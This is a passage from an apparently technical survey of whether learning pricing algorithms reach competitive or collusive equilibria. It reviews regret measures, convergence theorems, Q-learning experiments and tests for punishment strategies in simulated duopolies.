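A small example shows how much room this leaves. One customer per round buys from the cheaper of two firms, or from either with equal chance if the prices are equal. Costs are zero and the possible prices are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The stage game has two Nash equilibria, both firms at 1 and both at 2, and the better one gives each firm an average profit of 1. Now suppose that both firms charge 2 in half of the rounds and 4 in the other half, always together. Each then earns 1 in the first kind of round and 2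 in the second, an average of 1.5. Here is what a firm would have earned with a fixed price instead:

| Fixed price | Profit when the rival charges 2 | Profit when the rival charges 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

No fixed price would earn either firm more than 1.5, so neither has any regret, and the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because when both firms charge 4, either could charge 3 and earn 3 instead of 2. Both firms earn 50% more than in the best Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

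A stricter measure, internal regret, detects this. It measures how much the firm would have gained by replacing one price with another every time it charged the first, and here replacing 4 with 3 would have gained 1 each time. Algorithms that drive internal regret to zero reach the smaller set of correlated equilibria, where no firm gains by deviating even after learning the price the pattern assigns it. They reach this set much faster than random search finds Nash equilibria. But only the long-run frequencies converge, and Talebi notes that actual play can stay far from them for long stretches.

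The strength of the coarse guarantee depends on the demand. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner searched a game with nine prices for the coarse correlated equilibria furthest from the Nash equilibrium. With linear demand, the equilibria they found used only prices near the Nash equilibrium. When the firm with the lowest price took all the sales, the equilibria they found included dominated prices, meaning prices that another choice beats.

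Regret is also calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so it does not account for how the rival would have responded. Suppose two firms keep charging C in the two-price game because each would punish a price cut. Each would have earned 0.0304 more per round by always charging D against the same rival prices, so its regret grows steadily. D earns at least that much more than C whatever the rival charges, so a no-regret algorithm must charge D in nearly every round. It therefore cannot sustain collusion in this game, even when collusion is the more profitable equilibrium of the repeated game.

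### Games in which learning settles

In some games, learners can be shown to reach a Nash equilibrium. One such class is potential games, where a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player changes action alone. Each profitable change by one player raises this function, so with finitely many actions, a series of such changes must end at a Nash equilibrium. Bichler and co-authors prove that price competition with linear demand is a potential game. Price competition with logit or winner-takes-all demand generally is not. Fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the average of the rival's past actions, converges in potential games, and so does a learning algorithm called Exp3.

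Dominance-solvable games are another favourable case. In these games the repeated deletion of inferior actions, which Nisan and Zerah applied to the price grid, leaves a single outcome. The standard logit game works this way when prices are continuous and neither firm prices below cost. The following limits come from solving the best-reply condition repeatedly:

| Round of deletion | Lowest surviving price | Highest surviving price |
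|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.319 | 1.802 |
| 2 | 1.412 | 1.614 |
| 3 | 1.448 | 1.534 |
| 4 | 1.462 | 1.499 |

The range narrows toward the competitive price of 1.473. The first round eliminates the joint monopoly price of 1.925, because a firm would charge only 1.802 even if its rival had left the market.

In price competition with linear or logit demand, a firm's best price rises with its rival's price. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used that property in the early 1990s to show that a broad class of adaptive learning processes, including fictitious play, converges to the single equilibrium. The learners do not have to work out in advance which prices to rule out. Once firms rarely charge the highest prices, the next highest become less profitable than lower ones, and the learners drop those too.

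Milgrom and Roberts's learners observe their rivals' prices and know their own profit functions, but many pricing programs observe only the profit from the price they charged. Researchers call this bandit feedback.

### Which algorithms reach the competitive price

Bichler and co-authors extend the result to bandit feedback for a class of algorithms called mean-based. An algorithm is mean-based if it almost never picks a price when another would have earned clearly more on average against the prices rivals charged in all past rounds. The margin that counts as "clearly" must shrink to zero over time. Some versions of Exp3 are mean-based. Exp3 gives each price a weight, raises the weights of prices that did well, and picks prices at random in proportion to the weights.

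The proof follows the deletion argument. If rivals have mostly charged prices from some set, any price that is never a best reply to that set has a lower average profit, so each algorithm nearly stops using it. The set then shrinks and the step repeats. With probability 1, the algorithms end up charging almost only prices that survive every deletion. When the firm with the lowest price takes all the sales, only the Nash equilibrium survives. With linear or logit demand, a narrow band of grid prices around the competitive price survives, so the profit gain Δ cannot settle much above 0.12 on the standard logit grid. The result holds even if profits are noisy and firms start at different times.

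They then ran four common algorithms in five duopolies. Three had identical firms and differed in demand, which was winner-takes-all, linear or logit. The other two had firms with different costs. Each firm chose among 21 prices. Runs lasted 250,000 rounds, and they repeated every setting ten times. In the symmetric logit game, prices ranged from 1.00 to 2.00, with a competitive price of 1.50 and a monopoly price of 1.90.

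| Algorithm | How it picks a price | Result against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3, fixed exploration | At random, by weight | Near competitive after about 50,000 rounds with linear demand |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a guess of each price's profit from its current beliefs and takes the highest | Near competitive, sooner than Exp3 |
| ε-greedy | Best average so far, with occasional random prices | Near competitive, quickly |
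| UCB-Tuned | Best average plus a bonus for rarely tried prices | Well above competitive, and different from run to run |

None of the four algorithms conditions its price on past prices, so UCB-Tuned reached high prices without any means of punishing a price cut. Its prices fluctuated within each run, which makes its profits hard for a firm to predict.

The theorem and the main experiments cover different algorithms. The fixed-exploration version of Exp3 in the table is not mean-based, and the authors call the known mean-based versions impractical because they explore for so long. In separate tests with linear demand, they ran two mean-based algorithms, a version of Exp3 and multiplicative weights. Multiplicative weights uses counterfactual updating, so it also learns from the profits of prices it did not charge. Both algorithms reached low prices, but multiplicative weights took only a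 few rounds and Exp3 took far longer.

Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. In another test with logit demand, one firm had the market to itself for the first 50,000 rounds before a second entered. Prices then fell, but neither Exp3 nor Thompson sampling had fully returned to the competitive price by round 250,000. As a monopolist, the first firm had learned to avoid low prices, and the probability of trying them again could become almost zero. In a simulated cereal market with 24 products, about half of the Thompson sampling runs still had high prices after 500,000 rounds, which the authors attribute to slow learning. Whether the theorem is useful to a firm therefore depends on how many price changes the firm will make before costs or demand shift.

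### What changes when the algorithms remember prices

All these convergence results concern the stage game. When firms can react to past prices, they choose among strategies instead of prices, and the deletion argument no longer works. Deletion can never remove a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium, because that strategy is a best reply to another strategy that also survives. In the two-price game, All-Defect, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift all survive, and more strategies survive on larger price grids.

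Theorists treat a pricing game with memory as a stochastic game, a game whose state changes with the players' actions. Here the state is the last pair of prices. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) presents simple independent learning rules that provably converge, but only in zero-sum stochastic games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Pricing is not zero-sum, since both firms earn more at the monopoly price than at the competitive price.

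Theory supports the claim that pricing algorithms will find "the" equilibrium when the algorithms ignore past prices, the stage game has one equilibrium, and the theorems cover the learning method. Each condition matters. The theorems don't cover UCB-Tuned, for example, and Q-learners can price high even without memory. For Q-learners that condition on past prices, a proof of convergence still wouldn't show which of the many equilibria they reach.

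## Running the learners and testing whether they reached an equilibrium

No theorem covers Q-learners that react to past prices, so a firm has to run its algorithms and examine the result to learn how they will end up pricing. Calvano and colleagues developed a procedure for this in their 2020 experiment, and most later studies follow it. They ran the same pair of learners many times, stopped each run by a fixed rule, calculated whether each firm's strategy was a best reply to the other's, forced one firm to cut its price, and repeated the experiment with learners that had no memory. Researchers have since argued mostly about what these steps prove.

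### Many runs and a stopping rule

Both learners begin by choosing prices at random, and those early choices affect what they learn later, so a single run proves little. Calvano and colleagues made 1,000 runs at every setting. They combined 100 values of the learning rate α, from 0.025 to 0.25, with 100 values of the decay rate β, up to 0.00002, for ten million runs in total. If an outcome occurs in about half the runs at a setting, the margin of error on that share is three percentage points either way with 1,000 runs, compared with ten points with 100 runs.

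A run stopped once both firms' strategies had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, or after a billion periods if that never happened. In nearly all runs, the strategies stabilized before the billion-period limit. With settings in the middle of the grid (α = 0.125, β = 0.00001), this took 850,000 periods on average.

By then the learners have almost stopped exploring. In a run at that middle setting that ends in period 850,000, each firm picks a random price only about 35 times during the last 100,000 periods. Its table has 3,375 cells, and it can't correct a wrong estimate in a cell it no longer visits.

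Across the whole grid of settings the average profit gain Δ lay between 0.70 and 0.90. At the setting that Calvano and colleagues study most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004) it was 0.85, and the runs ended in these ways:

| Where the run ended | Share of runs | Average Δ | Share that were Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the same constant price | 27.7% | 0.866 | 68.6% |
| Each firm at a different constant price | 36.6% | 0.855 | 66.1% |
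| A cycle that repeats every two periods | 23.8% | 0.846 | 29.4% |
| A longer cycle | 11.9% | 0.793 | 2.5% |
| All runs | 100% | 0.849 | 50.5% |

Identical firms running identical software settled on the same constant price as each other in only slightly more than a quarter of runs. Those runs ended at ten different prices between 1.62 and 1.97. The most common was 1.78, in 19% of them, and the grid price nearest the monopoly price occurred in only 5%. A firm that trains its algorithm once can therefore be fairly confident of a price above the competitive one, but it can't predict which.

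Calvano and colleagues also paired settled learners with learners from other runs. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. So most of what a learner has learned is specific to its partner, and a test result for one pair does not carry over to another.

### Checking for best replies

To test whether a settled pair of strategies was an equilibrium, Calvano and colleagues held one firm's limit strategy fixed and calculated the other firm's exact best reply. They compared that reply with the strategy the second firm had learned, then repeated this with the firms swapped.

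One can limit this comparison to the states that the two firms keep visiting once they have settled, which economists call the path of play. If both firms charge constant prices, the path is a single state. Checking that state still covers every plan the firm could follow from there, including a long series of price changes, because the calculation uses the rival's whole rule. A pair of rules that passes is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. At the main setting, 50.5% of runs passed.

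The check on the path does not test whether a firm would want to carry out its own threats. Two Tit-for-Tat firms that both charge the high price would pass, although copying the rival is not a best reply after an accidental price cut. Finding such failures requires comparing each firm's strategy with its best reply in all 225 states. Calvano and colleagues report that their learners very rarely passed this fuller test, which they find unsurprising for programs that learn by trial and error.

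Calvano and colleagues also calculated the discounted profit lost by not playing the best reply, since a pass-or-fail test does not measure the size of the loss. At the main setting, the loss averaged 0.2% on the path and 1.8% over all states. The average on the path did not exceed 1.2% at any setting. In many of the failed runs, the learner had simply settled on the grid price just above the ideal one instead of the one just below, or the reverse.

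Those small losses seem inconsistent with the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, in which the best deviation raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because a percentage loss depends on whether one counts a single mistaken price or the whole mistaken rule. If the rival always charges 1.925 in the two-price game, a firm that also always charges 1.925 earns 0.0304 less per round than the possible 0.3679, a loss of 8.3%. If one counts only a single mistaken price followed by perfect play, the firm loses the same 0.0304 from a discounted total of 7.36, or 0.4%. At δ = 0.95 the two methods differ by a factor of 20.

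The profit gain Δ can't replace these tests, because a high Δ is no evidence that the learners found an equilibrium. Runs that ended in a Nash equilibrium had an average Δ of 0.854, against 0.849 for all runs, and the correlation between Δ and equilibrium play across the grid of settings was only 0.12. Calvano and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that high prices do not depend on the learners' mistakes.

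The two measures diverge further in more complicated markets. Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, but only modestly when the firms' costs differed. With large random swings in demand, it was still 0.70. But when a firm entered and left the market at random, Δ stayed just below 0.60 while fewer than 10% of runs were equilibria on the path.

### Forcing a price cut

Best-reply calculations test whether the firms reached an equilibrium, but they don't show how the firms keep prices high. To find out, Calvano and colleagues took settled pairs and forced one firm to undercut for a single period, charging whatever price would earn it the most in that period, while the other followed its learned rule. From the next period on, both firms followed their learned rules.

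In pairs that had settled at 1.78, when one firm was forced to cut its price, the other dropped its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.55, whatever the size of the cut. The firm that had cut ended up at about the same price, and both climbed back to 1.78 over the next five to seven periods. The forced cut cost the firm 3–4% of its discounted profit. Across all runs, more than 95% of forced cuts were unprofitable.

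The response to a small price cut counts against the idea that prices were just drifting back to a resting point. After one firm cut its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both firms charged about 1.55 in the next period, so prices first moved much further away. The firm that made the first cut could have returned to 1.78 instead, since its rival's price was still high when it chose, but its learned rule had it cut again. That makes sense if the rule had adapted to a coming price war.

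Den Boer and colleagues accept that the pattern occurs but reject the conclusion drawn from it. Their main argument uses the two-price pair from the first section. If one firm is forced to cut its price, the other punishes it and then forgives it. But the punishing firm could itself undercut in every round without the other firm responding, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

They add that the published curves and tables show averages over runs, which could hide many runs with quite different responses. They would like a formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme, a count of the runs that meet it, and tests with permanent price increases and decreases. In their own two-price simulations, more than half of the runs did not end at an equilibrium.

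The counterexample is correct but easy to detect, either by forcing the same cut on the other firm or by running the best-reply check on the path. It also can't be common in the 15-price experiment. The two firms are identical before they learn, so chance determines which one could profit from undercutting, and a test that forces one firm to cut would pick that firm about half the time. Since fewer than 5% of forced cuts were profitable, pairs with this one-sided weakness can make up at most about 10% of runs.

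However, 49.5% of runs failed the best-reply check, so about 40% of runs must have contained a profitable deviation that the forced cut did not try. On Calvano and colleagues' figures, most of these deviations would have added very little profit. The forced cut is useful for seeing what a punishment looks like, but it is a much weaker test of equilibrium than checking every deviation.

### Too little exploration, and the control without memory

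Den Boer and colleagues report that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin criticize inferring punishment from one-period price cuts and suggest that outcomes may only seem collusive because the learners explored too little. If a firm rarely tried undercutting in a given state, its estimate of what the lower price would earn may still be poor, so it keeps charging the high price because it never learned that a cut would be profitable.

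How serious this is depends on the settings. With α = 0.25 and four visits to a cell, the arbitrary starting value still makes up 32% of the estimate. With α = 0.15 and 20 visits, as in the main experiment, it makes up less than 4%. Calvano and colleagues found that equilibria were scarce when exploration was brief and more common when it was long. But Δ tended to be highest when α was low and exploration long, up to a point beyond which lowering α or extending exploration further reduced it. If too little exploration were the main cause of high prices, one would expect longer exploration to lower them.

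The 2020 paper also checks for failed learning by running learners without memory. These learners cannot punish, so if they still priced high, the method would be at fault, as seems to have happened in Waltman and Kaymak's experiments. Calvano and colleagues' learners without memory ended with a Δ only slightly above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce.

They ran a second control by making the firms less patient. As δ fell, Δ fell with it, from over 0.80 to 0.16 at δ = 0.35. Below δ = 0.35, Δ rose slightly, although theory predicts no collusion there. They attribute this rise to very impatient learners overwriting their old estimates too quickly, because δ also changes how fast the learner replaces old information. Once estimates have settled, new profits get a weight of about α(1 − δ), which at α = 0.15 is 0.0075 when δ = 0.95 and 0.15 when δ = 0.

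These controls are good evidence that memory and patience matter, as they should if the high prices depend on punishment. They are weaker evidence that the learners with memory learned well, because learning without memory is much easier. A learner without memory has 15 cells to fill, and at the main setting its random choices alone try each price about 17,000 times. A learner with memory has 3,375 cells, and its random choices visit each about 20 times. A method can succeed at the easy task and do badly at the hard one, so the controls should accompany the best-reply check, not replace it.

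### When firms take turns

Two firms' programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, used Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole's model, in which firms take turns setting prices and each price lasts two periods. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if prices are equal. Costs are zero, and the number of customers is one minus the lower price. Klein began with seven prices, spaced evenly from 0 to 1. A firm sees only its rival's current price when it moves, so its table has 49 cells.

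The joint monopoly price is 0.5, which earns each firm 0.125 per period. If both charge it and one firm drops to 0.333, that firm earns 0.222 in that period. If the rival answers with 0.167, the first firm then sells nothing, so it earns 0.222 over two periods instead of the 0.25 it would have earned by staying at 0.5. A quick response is enough to make undercutting unprofitable, even though neither firm remembers more than one price.

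Klein's competitive benchmark was a repeating price war with a profit of about 0.061 per period, because permanent pricing near cost is not a credible outcome when patient firms take turns setting prices. Each of 1,000 runs lasted 500,000 periods. Average profit ended between 0.061 and 0.125, and learners earned about 97% of what a best reply would have earned. Both firms were playing best replies in 667 runs, all of which had a constant price. The price was the monopoly price in 241 of these runs.

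With 25 prices instead of seven, almost no runs ended in an equilibrium. Prices fell step by step and then jumped back up, a pattern called an Edgeworth cycle. Maskin and Tirole had shown that such cycles can be an equilibrium, but in theirs each firm randomises between raising its price and waiting for the other to do so. A Q-learner that has stopped exploring always charges its highest-rated price, so it cannot randomise. In Klein's runs the same firm raised its price every time, while the other waited and took the larger profit. Only the firm that waited was playing a best reply.

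Average profit stayed above the competitive benchmark in both versions, but two thirds of the runs ended in an equilibrium with seven prices and almost none did with 25. A market analyst who saw only the average profit could not tell the two cases apart. Firms that let their algorithms choose from more prices for flexibility may lose the stable outcome they had in testing.

Cost shocks have a similar effect. *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* (Ballestero, 2022) used the turn-taking model with 13 prices and let both firms' costs jump at random between a high and a low value. When the jumps were small, the learners still reached constant prices or cycles. When they were large, only price wars remained, though profits stayed above the competitive level.

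### What an average leaves out

Klein also forced a price cut, in the 241 runs that had settled at the monopoly price of 0.5. In each run, the price jumps straight back to 0.5 after a few periods. The published average shows a gradual return only because the jumps come at different times. Calvano and colleagues' average also shows a gradual return, but the spread across their runs and the full map of one pair's strategies support a gradual return within individual runs.

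Average prices have the same problem. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda reran Klein's seven-price experiment 1,000 times and computed the average lower price and the average higher price over the last 50,000 periods of each run. The two averages are equal if the firms charged the same price throughout, and far apart if the firms were cycling or held different prices. Siegieda then used K-means, a standard clustering method, to group runs with similar pairs of averages.

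The groups included runs fixed at the monopoly price, runs fixed at some other price above the competitive level, and incomplete Edgeworth cycles. A minority of runs settled at the monopoly price. Averaging across runs can hide these differences. If half the runs settle at 0.5 and half at 0.333, the average is 0.417, which no firm could have charged because it is not on the price grid. A set of cycling runs could produce the same average. A regulator would want to treat these cases differently, and a firm would want to know which one it was in.

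Grouping by price cannot show which groups are equilibria, and neither can Siegieda's additional check. As printed, the check compares the value a learner assigns to its chosen price with the highest value in its own table. A learner that has stopped exploring always chooses its highest-valued price, so it passes even if its estimates are wrong. Klein compared each learner's strategy with a best reply calculated from the rival's actual strategy, so a learner with wrong estimates can fail.

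### Faster learners

All these experiments run far longer than a firm could wait. Frick replaced Q-learning with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks. A critic network estimates the long-run value of each price given the two prices last charged. An actor network turns those two prices into a bell curve over possible next prices, from which the firm draws its price. Training fits the critic to observed profits and shifts the actor's curve towards prices with high estimated values.

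Frick's learners can charge any price in the standard range, and they maximise average profit instead of discounted profit. They do not store their estimates in a table, so each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. The method has to keep a set amount of randomness in its choice of price on average, but it can use less where one price is clearly best and more where its estimates are poor.

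The actor never stops randomising, so the rule of 100,000 unchanged periods does not apply. Frick chose to stop all 100 runs after 50,000 periods, so that figure is not a measured settling time. It is equivalent to almost six years at one price change an hour.

By then Δ ranged from about 0.10 to 0.60 across runs, with a mean of about 0.30. The mean is well below the Q-learners' 0.85. It is also below the Δ that two firms would get by charging random prices, which Frick puts at about 0.40 and den Boer and colleagues put at 0.50 for the 15-price grid.

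Frick then froze the learned strategies, removed their randomness and forced each firm in turn to make its most profitable one-period price cut. The cut did not pay in 36% of these tests (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). Each run had two tests, so the share of runs in which neither firm's cut paid is at most 36%, and it is lower if only one firm's cut paid in some runs.

The share of unprofitable price cuts is also hard to read as a measure of collusion. Undercutting gains little near the competitive price, so a cut can be unprofitable without any punishment, and the test is informative only when prices are high. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41% of cuts were unprofitable. The share fell to 29% at 30,000 periods and then rose to 36%.

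When a cut was profitable, it typically raised profit by a few hundredths of a percent or less. But Frick averaged the gain over 100 periods, which makes any one-period gain look small. By Frick's arithmetic, an unpunished cut that raises profit by 20% for one period counts as a gain of 0.2% over 100 periods, or 1% at δ = 0.95. A firm that could make such a cut every period without being punished would gain 20%. Frick tested longer deviations only for cuts that were unprofitable when made once, and 83% of those were still unprofitable when repeated for five periods.

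In the runs that passed, the rival answered a price cut with one period of low prices, and the two firms then raised their prices in matching steps. The firms' response can depend on the size of the cut. In the run that Frick maps in full, the firms had two resting points, one near the competitive price and one above the monopoly price. They returned to the high one after a small cut, but moved to the low one and stayed there after a large cut. Testing only one size of cut would misrepresent how this pair behaves.

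Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another common neural-network method. It reached a Δ above 0.80 in around 5,000 periods, ten times faster than soft actor-critic and with nearly three times the profit gain. But it charged high prices whatever the rival did, so any competitor could have undercut it without provoking a response. It would look like the most collusive algorithm in the study if judged by speed and profit alone.

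### Warning signs in a claim about pricing algorithms

Den Boer and colleagues set a high bar for calling an algorithm collusive in practice. They want demand that is random and unknown to the firms, profit measured over the whole period of use, no synchronised start, and good results against rivals that use other algorithms. Few experiments meet all of that. Even for a claim about a simulation, some omissions should make a reader cautious:

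- The authors report a high Δ without the figure for random pricing on the same price grid. That figure depends heavily on the grid, and den Boer and colleagues get about −0.51 on one centred on the competitive price.
- They treat steady prices as proof that learning is over. Learners can keep changing their strategies while prices stand still.
- They check for best replies using the learner's own estimates instead of the rival's actual strategy.
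- They call the gain from deviating small without saying how many periods they averaged over.
- They force a price cut on one firm only, of one size and for one period.
- They draw the response to a cut as an average, or only for the runs that passed an earlier test, without saying what share of runs that was.
- They have no control in which the learners lack the memory to punish.

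## Working out why the learners reached one outcome and not another

The tests in the previous section identify the outcome two learners reached, but not its cause. The cause is easiest to trace in the two-price game, where den Boer and colleagues tracked both firms' strategies through 1,000 runs with δ = 0.95, α = 0.15 and an exploration probability of ε = exp(−0.0001t).

### Reaching a collusive equilibrium and keeping it

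As calculated earlier, heavy exploration rules out Grim Trigger until period 6,633 and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift until period 12,308. In the runs, All-Defect pairs spread first, and each collusive strategy starts to spread only after the period calculated for it. By about period 40,000, 41% of the runs have moved to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Another 3.6% end at All-Defect and 2.4% at Grim Trigger, while about 53% settle on pairs that are not equilibria.

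To get from All-Defect to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, both firms must come to rate C above D in the state (C,C). Two firms that prefer D reach that state only when both pick C at random in the same round. This happens with probability ε²/4, which is 0.021 in period 12,308 and 0.00008 in period 40,000. The expected number of such rounds is about 107 after period 12,308 and less than one after period 40,000.

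Each coincidence gives the learners only a chance to settle on C. If both charge C again in (C,C), each raises its estimate for C. If both charge D, each lowers its estimate for D, which also makes C more attractive relative to D. But if they charge different prices, the firm that charged C earns 0.1180 and lowers its estimate for C, while the other earns 0.3679 and raises its estimate for D. The firms also have to switch at about the same time, because a firm that switches to C long before its rival keeps earning 0.1180 and soon switches back.

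A calculation with the update rule shows that a pair that has reached Win-Stay-Lose-Shift can stop playing it. Without exploration, the correct estimates in (C,C) are 6.750 for C and 6.672 for D. If the rival then charges D at random, the firm that charged C earns 0.1180, and its estimate for C drops to 6.701. Each later round at the high price closes only 0.75% of the shortfall. If the rival cuts its price at random again within about 50 rounds, the estimate for C falls below the one for D, and the firm starts to undercut.

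The rival makes such a random cut about once every 7 rounds in period 12,308 and about once every 109 rounds in period 40,000. So Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is an equilibrium from period 12,308, but the learners can rarely stay in it before exploration has fallen much further, and by then they have few chances left to reach it.

How quickly exploration fades therefore matters a great deal. Den Boer and colleagues varied the decay rate β, with 1,000 new runs for each value. The table also includes the expected number of coincidences, calculated from the decay formula.

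| Decay rate β | Win-Stay-Lose-Shift possible from period | Expected joint random C's after that | Runs ending at Win-Stay-Lose-Shift or Grim Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | about 10,700 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | about 1,070 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | about 107 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | about 11 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | about 1 | 1% |

With fast decay, the learners stop exploring before they have had a real chance to coordinate. Slower decay helps only up to a point. Decay a hundred times slower than in the main experiment adds nine percentage points and delays the earliest possible date to period 1.2 million.

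Most pairs that miss an equilibrium still charge high prices. At the end of the main experiment, both firms charged C in about 75% of rounds. Even if every Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and Grim Trigger pair did so in every round, the pairs outside equilibrium must have done so in about 60% of theirs.

The costly mismatch described earlier, with one firm on Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and the other on Grim Trigger, can have occurred in only a few percent of runs. A given firm ended with Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in 43% of runs, and both firms did in 41%, so a firm that learned this strategy nearly always had a rival that had learned it too.

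Den Boer and colleagues also tried to speed up learning by starting exploration at 0.292, where Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is already about to become an equilibrium, but convergence was still slow and only about 36% of runs reached it. Raising δ toward 1 made the collusive equilibria disappear from the results, although in theory patience makes collusion easier to sustain. They suggest that the correct table entries grow without limit as δ approaches 1, so the learners stop exploring before their estimates reach the correct values. However, making exploration decay ten times more slowly did not prevent the decline in collusive equilibria.

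The timing problem disappears if the two firms share one table, because they then switch together. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that such learners, starting from All-Defect, move to Win-Stay-Lose-Shift with high probability if α and ε are small enough. The theorem does not apply to firms that learn independently, each with its own table.

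### When exploration never stops

When exploration fades, the learners keep whichever strategies they hold as it runs out. A firm in a changing market may have to keep exploring, and then no pair of strategies is final. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore keep α and ε constant and measure the share of time that learners spend in each strategy pair. They prove that if α is small enough, the learners keep returning to every pair in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy. They also conjecture that the time shares approach the same values from any starting point.

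To predict those shares, Meylahn and Schäfer ask how easily the learners leave each equilibrium. A firm leaves when its Q-values for the two prices switch order in some state, which is most likely where they are closest. They therefore measure an equilibrium's stability by its smallest gap between the best and second-best Q-value.

Applying their method to the standard profits with exploration switched off gives a gap of 0.1049 in every state under All-Defect, because charging C instead of D costs a firm that amount once. Under Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, an undercut in (C,C) gains 0.0304 now and loses 0.1146 a round later, so at δ = 0.95 the gap is 0.95 × 0.1146 − 0.0304, or about 0.0785. Meylahn and Schäfer multiply all profits by 1 − δ, which makes the gaps about 0.0052 for All-Defect and 0.0039 for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, so All-Defect is harder to leave.

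Their general formula gives the same answer. Without exploration, Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is the more stable of the two if

δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P) = 0.1353/0.1146 ≈ 1.18

Win-Stay-Lose-Shift is more stable than All-Defect only if (1 + δ)(R − P) > T − S. Even for a very patient firm, with δ close to 1, joint high pricing must therefore earn more than joint low pricing by over half of the difference between the best and worst profit in a single round. With the standard profits, it earns more by only 46% of that difference, so All-Defect is more stable in this game however patient the firms are. Exploration makes Win-Stay-Lose-Shift even less stable. At ε = 0.1 its gap shrinks to about 0.0024, while the gap for All-Defect stays at about 0.0051.

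This seems to conflict with the 41% of runs that ended at Win-Stay-Lose-Shift and the 3.6% that ended at All-Defect. But exploration faded in those runs, which eventually makes every pair hard to leave, so the outcome depends on which pair the learners entered last. When den Boer and colleagues fixed ε at 0.1, they found substantially less collusion, as we would expect from the gaps.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested their formula on 13,680 combinations of profits and settings, with δ between 0.55 and 0.85. They simulated each combination from ten starting points for 200 million periods and checked whether the learners spent most of their time in cooperative or uncooperative strategy pairs. They scored the predictions by macro F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms for each outcome. A perfect score is 1, and always predicting the same outcome gives at most 0.5. The formula scored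 about 0.91 or 0.92 at each combination of α and ε.

It is better at predicting when low prices stop dominating than when high prices start to. It scored about 0.95 on whether both firms charged D most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 on whether both charged C most of the time. Near the boundary, the firms often charged different prices.

Caution is also warranted because the standard δ of 0.95 lies outside the tested range. At α = ε = 0.025 the score fell to 0.82, because the time shares had not yet settled after 200 million periods, or about 23,000 years of hourly price changes. The gap also does not account for how easily learners enter a pair or how much their estimates fluctuate once there. With the standard profits, δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.1, the smallest gap for Grim Trigger is about 0.012, twice that for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, yet Grim Trigger was almost absent from the simulations.

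### High prices without memory

Calvano and colleagues found that learners without memory priced close to the competitive level, and took this as evidence that their other learners relied on punishment. Xu and Zhao (2024) point out in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* that this control removed memory and set δ to zero at the same time.

Xu and Zhao ran learners without memory in a market where customers buy from the cheaper firm. The firms chose among ten prices from 0.1, the competitive price, to 1. With δ = 0, the average settled price never exceeded 0.20. With δ = 0.95, it stayed above 0.69 for every α up to 0.8. Giving the learners one period of memory raised prices when δ was below about 0.65 and lowered them when δ was higher. In that market, at least, learners can settle on high prices without the memory they would need to punish a price cut.

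In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza explain why learners reach one outcome and not another. In one of their examples, costs are zero and each firm can charge 2 or 0.5. The number of customers is three minus the lower price. If both firms charge 2, each earns 1, and if both charge 0.5, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing, so 0.5 is the better price whatever the rival does.

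Now suppose the learners have δ = 0, α = 0.15 and no exploration. Each starts with a profit estimate of 1 for the high price and 1.25 for the low one, which is correct if its rival charges 2. Both firms therefore charge 0.5 and earn 0.625. After four rounds each firm's estimate for the low price has fallen below 1, so both go back to charging 2, earn 1 and stay there.

The estimate of 1 for the high price of 2 is wrong when the rival charges 0.5, but neither firm finds this out because neither has charged 2 in such a round. The firms learn separately, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling.

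Exploration does not necessarily break the link. While both firms charge the high price, occasional experiments with the low price earn a good profit, so the estimate for the low price climbs. Eventually one firm switches to it. The other then earns little at the high price and soon follows. Both now earn a poor profit, and the estimate for the low price falls quickly because they use it in nearly every round. They rarely try the high price, so its estimate still reflects the period when both charged it. Both soon return to the high price, and the cycle starts again. Prices rise and fall as if the firms were punishing and forgiving each other, although neither can react to a past price.

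Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how much exploration stops this, using a game in which two players each have two dollars and can put them into a shared pot. The pot grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money is always the better choice for each player alone. They replace the learners' small random steps with smooth average motion, and assume that both start with the same estimates. Learners can then keep cooperating for at least half the time if

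ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

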